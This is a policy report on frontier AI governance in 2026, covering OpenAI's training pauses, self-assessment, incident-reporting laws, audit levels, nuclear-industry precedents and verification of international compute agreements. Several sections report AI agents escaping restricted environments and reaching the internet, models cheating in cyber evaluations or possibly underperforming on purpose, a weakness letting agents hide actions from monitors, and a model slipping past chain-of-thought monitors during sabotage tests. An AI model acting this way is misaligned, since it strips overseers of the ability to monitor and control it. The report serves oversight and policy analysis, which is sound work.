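OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped any training, testing or internal use of its most capable models that involved tools. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI said that none of the routes was easy to use without being detected by its monitors.

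OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The search also uncovered a flaw in a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers then released a corrected version. The general halt had ended by the time OpenAI described these changes on 23 October.

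Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a test can stop a release, because OpenAI had a finished model and a release date, and its own test results changed the plan. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made the decision because of the framework or because of bad publicity in the preceding weeks.

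### Companies that grade their own work

Most of the evidence about Astra comes from OpenAI, which profits from releasing it. Outside testers provide a partial check. AISI found a weakness in GPT-5.5's protections before OpenAI released the model earlier in 2026. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe.

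Much the same happened in October. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production protections, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

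If the company's account is right, outsiders improved the system in both cases. A second test after the repair would have shown whether the account was right, and asking for one is a much smaller demand than giving the tester a veto.

The best defence of self-assessment is that a developer knows its model better than anyone else and can test it for longer. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in Astra used information about the model's reasoning that ordinary users never see, and found weaknesses that the company then addressed. Publishing the thresholds also lets critics check whether the company keeps to them. These points support having companies run most of the tests, but they are a weaker argument for letting companies alone decide what the results mean.

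In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company with good but secret security would score poorly. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded companies' risk management in 2025 and gave Anthropic the highest score, at 35%. OpenAI got 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Both studies predate the changes of 2026.

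On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. This would be a stronger check because they could follow a model through training and internal use, whereas most outside testers see it only shortly before release. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not other companies joined, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

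By late October there was no clear public evidence that either company had put such evaluators in place. The METR and Redwood review comes closest, but it was a pilot. The companies would still have to settle what an embedded evaluator may see and publish, and whether a company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. The pilot is a good argument for embedding evaluators, because the reviewers found a hole in OpenAI's internal monitoring that a tester given only a finished model could not have found.

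### Competition and the promise to pause

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, while its rivals keep building models that may be just as dangerous. Critics have long predicted that competition would lead companies to weaken their thresholds, and they can cite evidence from both leading developers.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if its protections fell behind its models' abilities. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved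 the right to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections.

A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that the world may end up less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure is also worth little, and it may be better for the company to admit beforehand that it wouldn't keep it. But each company can claim to be the careful one, and outsiders can't easily check which one is.

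One point against the critics is that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in the summer of 2026 without waiting for each other, despite intense competition. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. But one of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, although some work stayed on hold for longer. They show that a company will accept a delay of weeks after a public embarrassment. Nobody has yet tested whether one would accept a delay of many months that let a rival overtake it. A law that bound every developer, or an international agreement to slow down, would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing.

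OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The old version needed work because it paid too little attention to dangers during training. But a company that can rewrite a threshold just as its models reach it can also weaken it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI and rated voluntary company commitments the most weakly designed. Rost made the ratings alone and notes that another analyst might judge some cases differently.

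### Models that recognise a test

A pre-release test is useful only if the model behaves the same way after release. Frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would or hide their abilities.

AISI reported in July that every model it examined had sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations by taking an action that was prohibited or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Cheating may make a model appear more capable than it is, which would at least err on the side of caution, but a low score could also be misleading if the model deliberately underperformed.

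Testers try to detect this by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way than Sol. Astra writes less and has more control over what it writes. In one experiment, researchers told models to follow an odd rule in their chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters, while solving a problem. For chains of similar length, Astra managed this 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can obey such a rule might also be able to leave out an incriminating thought.

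OpenAI then told Astra to carry out sabotage without being noticed. Astra sometimes got past a monitor that read only its chain of thought, but a sensitive monitor that could also see its actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's confidence in this finding and argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

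Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AISI could not determine, after its own incident, whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people or believed everything was part of the exercise. A model trained in artificial exercises could mistake a real company's network for another exercise.

The best reply to the objection is to stop relying on tests alone. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in most of its public products and in its own offices, so it can compare Astra's behaviour in real work with its behaviour in tests. The monitor can pause a task, but it runs while the agent works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm may occur before it pauses the task.

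Testers can also make their exercises more realistic, but when AISI did so by connecting its tests to the live internet, real people became targets. The institute has since tightened its internet controls and is redesigning its tests to keep them realistic without letting agents act outside them. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with its offline training, because a model trained only on stored web pages may more easily distinguish the real internet from a simulated one.

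## Incident reports and outside audits for AI developers

Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to disclose them, or from outsiders the companies chose to let in. Several governments want to require developers to report serious incidents and to let independent auditors check their safety claims.

An incident report lowers risk if it lets somebody fix a fault before the fault does more damage. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there made the same mistake, but their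 reactor was at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had written memos about the danger, but no warning had reached the Three Mile Island operators.

OpenAI may have missed a similar chance. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the company detected irregular activity by its agents in May 2026, two months before the agents attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported this activity promptly, it and its rivals might have checked how well they isolated their tests, although they might not have found the flaw in time.

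Auditors with access to a company's records can check claims that outsiders can't, such as a claim that the company released the same model it tested. Staff may also take more care when they know that someone will check their work.

### The duties and their dates

The table shows the main rules as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
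|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (fines possible since 2 August 2026) | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP of training compute | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
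| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly from 1 January 2028, if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord (signed 29 September 2026) | Six companies | None | Yes, but on no fixed terms | None |

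The European fines are much larger. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states would cost it at most $1 million.

The state laws share a template, to which Illinois added audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. The state can request the report itself.

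California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence on which to base later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own protections and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

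Two further California laws, signed in 2026, address part of that gap. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws should make good auditors easier to find, but they do not require developers to hire one.

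In the White House accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists these as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a friendly evaluator, share very little information with it and still keep its promise.

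### An attack that fell below the threshold

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of SB 53, and the state decided the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable incident by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make them do so. It is much harder to show that a break-in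 with no injuries and limited financial damage showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Reports are meant to give the government information such as whether a model was deceptive, but a company may have to investigate for weeks to find that out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that show that protections failed, including events involving unreleased models. The extra burden would be small because California asks for little. A report must give the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it involved a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But such a short report would have left most questions about the July attack unanswered, so Arnold and Llerena also want officials to have powers to investigate.

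In November 2026 a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended widening the list of incidents that developers must report and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The wider list matters more, because the deadline applies only to incidents that must be reported. The panel also proposed compulsory testing by licensed auditors, who would give regulators their unredacted findings, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the proposals are not binding until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

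There has been very little enforcement. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks. No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of the laws in the table. The EU has been able to do so for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. Even in California, the chair of the assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

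Outsiders can't easily find out, because the public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would publish its first summary in 2027. So there is almost no evidence yet on whether these laws have prevented anything, though in one clear case a law missed an incident it might have been expected to catch.

### Four levels of audit

The word "audit" can mean a few weeks of experiments with a finished model or years of access to a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

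| Level | Access the auditor needs | Duration | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between written policy and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of compute use and decisions; staff interviews | Months | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
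| 3, high | The full inner workings of every model; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

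At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for how it works. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Audits should expose most deliberate concealment only at level 3 and above, and only level 4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat.

Miles Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. These forecasts come from supporters of such audits, and Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes them. Their cost estimates are also guesses, as they acknowledge.

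The best argument for going beyond level 1 is that an auditor's correct conclusion about one product may not hold for the whole company. The public version of a model may be well protected while engineers run a more capable version internally with its filters off. This was the case at OpenAI in July, and auditors who examined only the company's public products would have missed it.

Outsiders' limited access also restricted what they could learn afterwards. METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's internal records, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's protections had worked or how well the company had responded. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's managers had known since May, which an auditor with a legal right to set the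 scope could have asked about.

### What reactor operators did after Three Mile Island

No country has run compulsory AI audits for long enough to judge whether they work. The nearest tested precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear power companies set up to inspect one another. They founded it within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979.

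About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people, many of them on loan from other operators, spends two weeks at a plant watching crews work. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the scores, but it reveals them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees found that executives hated to look bad in front of their peers. Operators also have a financial incentive to score well, because their mutual insurance company requires INPO membership and considers the scores when it sets premiums. INPO also collects reports of faults and sends the lessons to every plant, which nobody had done after the stuck valve of 1977.

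The operators accepted this because they shared a risk. Another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them.

Performance then improved a great deal. In 2010 INPO's president, James Ellis, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that the typical number was now zero. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, counted a little under one significant event per reactor a year in the late 1980s and a few hundredths of one by the mid-2000s. These figures are strong evidence of improvement because such events were common enough at first for a fall to be meaningful.

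It is harder to say how much of the fall INPO caused. After the accident the NRC also stationed inspectors at the plants and ordered changes to equipment, training and control rooms. Owners had a commercial motive too, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Every US operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with.

One case suggests that peer pressure needed a regulator behind it. INPO, which had no power to close a plant, had criticised Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the chief executive soon left.

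The inspections could also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. A low rate of shutdowns is also weak evidence about the risk of very rare disasters. Japanese reactors, for example, had few unplanned shutdowns in the years before the Fukushima accident of 2011.

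INPO probably did make American reactors safer, since it directly addressed the causes of the 1979 accident. But AI companies would find its peer inspections hard to copy. In 1979 most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing each other their methods. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a competitor's secrets. INPO's scores may be easier to copy, as independent auditors could grade each developer and show the grades to all the chief executives. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but did not promise to share audit results. They also have no federal AI regulator to back them as the NRC backs INPO.

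### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will audit. Staff time and delay could cost more, especially just before a release. Arnold and Llerena favour regularly scheduled reports, partly because they remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch.

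Companies worry more that an auditor with deep access could leak a training method or let a thief reach the model's weights. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and on its monitored computers, as buyers' advisers do in some corporate takeovers. A secure computing environment can also let auditors run tests without seeing the model or revealing their questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Some confidentiality may even help. INPO's supporters say that operators speak frankly because the reports stay private, though this is safe only if a regulator can read the reports.

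Auditors who depend on a developer for work have a reason to be lenient with it. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The Illinois law bans auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the California panel's suggestion that state officials, not developers, should assign the auditors. Over two years, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report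 falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The trial can't show which change mattered most, and measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model.

The hardest objection to answer is that too few people can audit AI developers. An auditor needs to understand AI, security and biology, and the companies under audit hire the same specialists. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. INPO borrowed inspectors from the nuclear industry, but borrowing inspectors from AI developers would bring back the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, which would protect auditors' independence but further reduce the number of people available.

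Only a handful of developers, however, are large enough to need the Illinois audits, and they have until 2028 to prepare. A few good teams could audit them at level 1 or 2. If lawmakers demand more than the available auditors can do, auditors may approve developers after checking only their paperwork, and the public would trust those developers more than it should.

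## How an international agreement on AI development could be verified

Americans can use the audits that Illinois will require to check whether an AI company keeps its own rules. The audits would not reassure a Chinese official deciding whether to slow down China's AI industry, because the auditors work for American companies under American law. If rival governments agreed on a limit, each would need verification it could trust even while expecting the other to cheat.

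### What an agreement might limit, and who wants one

Governments could cap the size of training runs, ban the release of a model until testers have examined it, or forbid risky kinds of research, such as experiments in which AI systems design their own successors. The research ban would be the hardest to check, because a forbidden experiment might need only a few chips, while a large training run fills a huge building for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, since checking anything smaller could mean intruding on ordinary computers.

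*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible, more modest agreement in which the United States and China would promise to declare every training run above a certain size and let it be monitored. Both could keep building AI without a cap, but neither could surprise the other as easily.

Those calling for an agreement include the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation between governments. The usual argument for acting together is that a country that holds back alone weakens its own industry and still faces the dangers of its rival's AI.

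The US government has refused to slow AI development. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The US-Chinese dialogue covers incident warnings and testing methods. Neither government has announced talks on limiting AI development, so people working on verification are preparing for an agreement that may never be reached.

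### The chips behind a large training run

Suppose an agreement covers training runs of 5 × 10^26 operations or more, which is 50 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A developer wants to finish such a run in 100 days. Its chips can do 10^15 operations a second at peak, but they average a third of that because they are often idle until data arrives.

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.
2. In that time one chip does 8.64 million × 10^15 ÷ 3, or about 2.9 × 10^21 operations.
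3. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by that figure gives about 175,000 chips.
4. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs about 250 megawatts.

That is roughly a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, the chips alone would cost more than $5 billion. Taking longer would help a cheat only a little, because a year-long run would still need about 48,000 chips and nearly 70 megawatts, and the model would be finished nine months later.

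A site used for frontier training runs needs a very large electricity supply and gives off heat that infrared sensors can detect from a distance. It also needs advanced chips, which fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Together, these facts make a frontier training run much easier to notice than most other software work.

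But heat and electricity readings show only that many computers are running, not whether they are training an AI or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such readings would give a false alarm.

A developer could also split training between sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. The largest models are far bigger, and it is unclear whether this method can scale to them. Because it might, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

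### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims:

- the developer's chips really did the work that it declared;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- known data centres did no other large jobs;
- nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A party that wants to cheat will breach whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three claims but only a 20% chance of finding hidden chips, it will hide chips, and the whole system will be only about 20% effective.

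Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification: records made by the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors combined with re-running samples of the work, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four claims. The table lists some parts of these layers separately and adds methods from the other two reports.

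| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspections | How many chips are at a site | Exists | A chip looks the same whatever it computes |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Exists | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Exists in other fields | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
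| Chip register | Chips missing from declared sites | Needs engineering, but no new science | Chips sold before the register began |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software version needs engineering | A thief could copy the chip's secret key |
| Records made by the chip | Which software and data it used | Prototype | Hackers have broken similar protections |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared training took place | Early methods, not yet secure | A developer might fake the records |
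| Power and other sensors | Undeclared work at a known site | Analysis needs inventing | Too imprecise to find small jobs |
| Network taps | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Strongest form needs inventing | Makers would have to redesign hardware |
| Joint approval before a run can start | Nothing, but it could block a forbidden run | Idea only | One government might block everyone |

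### From counting chips to checking their work

Inspections could start as soon as governments let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart describe teams that count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. A register would track each new chip from the factory until it is destroyed, and inspectors would check a random sample.

Chips could also help to prove their location. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

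Finding out what a chip computes is much harder. One approach is for the chip to run only approved control software, which signs a record of each job with a secret key. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the features this needs, which Nvidia calls Confidential Computing. They can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, as in the British institute's small trial with Anthropic. But Ansari reports that this protection does not yet work across many H100s at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

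The bigger problem is that the party being inspected owns the chips and can take them apart. Researchers have often broken protections of this kind. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Nobody can repair a weakness in a chip's design once the chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion.

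Ansari replies that the protection doesn't have to be unbreakable. As with an IAEA seal, it may be enough that inspectors can find signs of tampering. A government's laboratory could easily alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be prohibitively expensive. This argument is strong for tampering after delivery but weaker for a flaw planted at the factory, because that flaw would be in every chip.

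Other methods monitor the chips from outside, on the assumption that the chips' own reports will be false. During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. Inspectors can pick two consecutive copies, repeat the segment of training between them on computers that both governments trust, and see whether they get nearly the same result. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the developer has lied about 2% of them. Checking 100 at random gives a 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, chance of finding at least one false segment. The check takes 1% of the computation of the original run, which about 1,750 chips could do in 100 days.

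To check that a site did only its declared work, inspectors would compare the electricity its chips used with the amount that work should have needed, because re-running the work doesn't reveal what else the chips did. If inspectors can measure electricity use only to within 5%, a site with 175,000 chips could hide 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is a twentieth of the run in the example but more than twice the EU's threshold. Electricity sensors would therefore suit an agreement that can tolerate small violations.

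Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting a site's wiring to limit what its chips can be used for. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering users sends out only text. A group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a slow link to the outside could serve users but would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any software. However, Ansari warns that newer training methods can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, so a link slow enough to hinder them might also be too slow for ordinary work.

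The methods that rely on people need much less preparation. The published credits for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, name 287 people at the company. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With a secret team of 20, that chance falls to 18%. A government could also choose its team for loyalty and watch them closely, so Baker and colleagues suggest that staff meet inspectors regularly in person, which makes it harder to silence them. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

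Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors wide access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Governments that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to accept many foreign inspectors in their data centres. They could keep most of the inspectors out by waiting for better chips, but Ansari's sources expect those chips to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

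### How much a government would have to reveal

Every check can also aid spying. Inspectors who learn how many chips a site has, how they are connected and when they are in use may work out how fast a country could build a military system. Daley argues that this creates a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying, and critics in the other country use that doubt to demand more access.

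In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. No instrument could have shown which number was right, because each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

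To protect a developer's secrets, inspectors' programs could examine its records in a computing centre guarded by both governments and report only "pass" or "fail". Daley thinks governments should test such systems together before they negotiate, as seismologists from many countries did with seismic monitoring for two decades before the test-ban treaty of 1996. He also says nobody yet knows whether any system could keep the secrets safe from a determined state.

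### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use and looked for an AI counterpart to each. The table compares some of the main tools.

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | What transfers | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Register of chips | Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a tank | They emit no radiation for border guards to detect |
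| Significant quantity | Threshold in operations | Inspectors get a clear line to enforce | Better software keeps reducing the operations needed |
| Seals and cameras | The same, on server racks and doors | Nearly everything, since data centres already have cameras | A camera can't see a calculation |
| Checks of a plant's design | Checks for hidden rooms during construction | Nearly everything | They reveal nothing about secret sites |
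| Environmental samples | Readings of heat and electricity | Both can point to undeclared activity | A uranium particle shows the level of enrichment, while heat shows only that machines are on |
| Visits at short notice | The same | The legal powers | A cheat might delete a model before the visit |
| Database of public information | Database of model releases, research papers and chip shipments | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent | Secret projects leave few public traces |
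| Voluntary reports by states | Fuller safety documents from developers | Companies already publish some | They can leave out bad news |

Krawec rates the public database as the most feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail, and voluntary reports as moderately feasible. She rates a compulsory inventory of hardware as the least feasible, because no international body has the power to demand one. The tools that are easiest to copy are therefore also the weakest against a government that wants to cheat. They could still help, because the IAEA is effective partly because it compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish.

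### Whether the world needs an IAEA for AI

Several researchers have proposed an international agency to verify an agreement on AI development. Ansari describes a plan by Haydn Belfield that combines national regulation, an International AI Agency, a chip treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of companies and governments. Another proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", would build limits into chips so that they stop after a set number of operations.

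China would more readily accept an international agency's inspectors in its data centres than American officials. The agency could also cover other countries that host large data centres, where a company might otherwise move a forbidden training run. Smaller countries, which lack large intelligence services, would have some way of knowing whether the great powers were complying.

Critics object that the IAEA took decades to build and can work only where governments let it, as Iran has shown. A new agency for AI would have the same weakness. Giving it the power to switch off chips remotely would solve that problem in theory, but few governments would buy chips that foreigners could disable, especially while the United States and its allies dominate the supply. Proposals to require a majority of governments to approve a shutdown have not been worked out in detail.

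The IAEA's history suggests that AI verification could start small. Baker's earlier study of nuclear inspections found that all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. The agency first inspected only research reactors, covered whole countries' declared plants later, and began looking systematically for secret plants only in the 1990s. Its founders would have considered unannounced visits an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. A modest AI agency that kept a chip register and tested inspection methods could give governments similar experience. But the IAEA's inspections took more than 30 years to develop in this way, and progress sped up only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb.

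### What states have accepted before

In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days working with arms-control data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, and some looked for lessons for AI. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements on a scale of 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of methods and how much access inspectors had.

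| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

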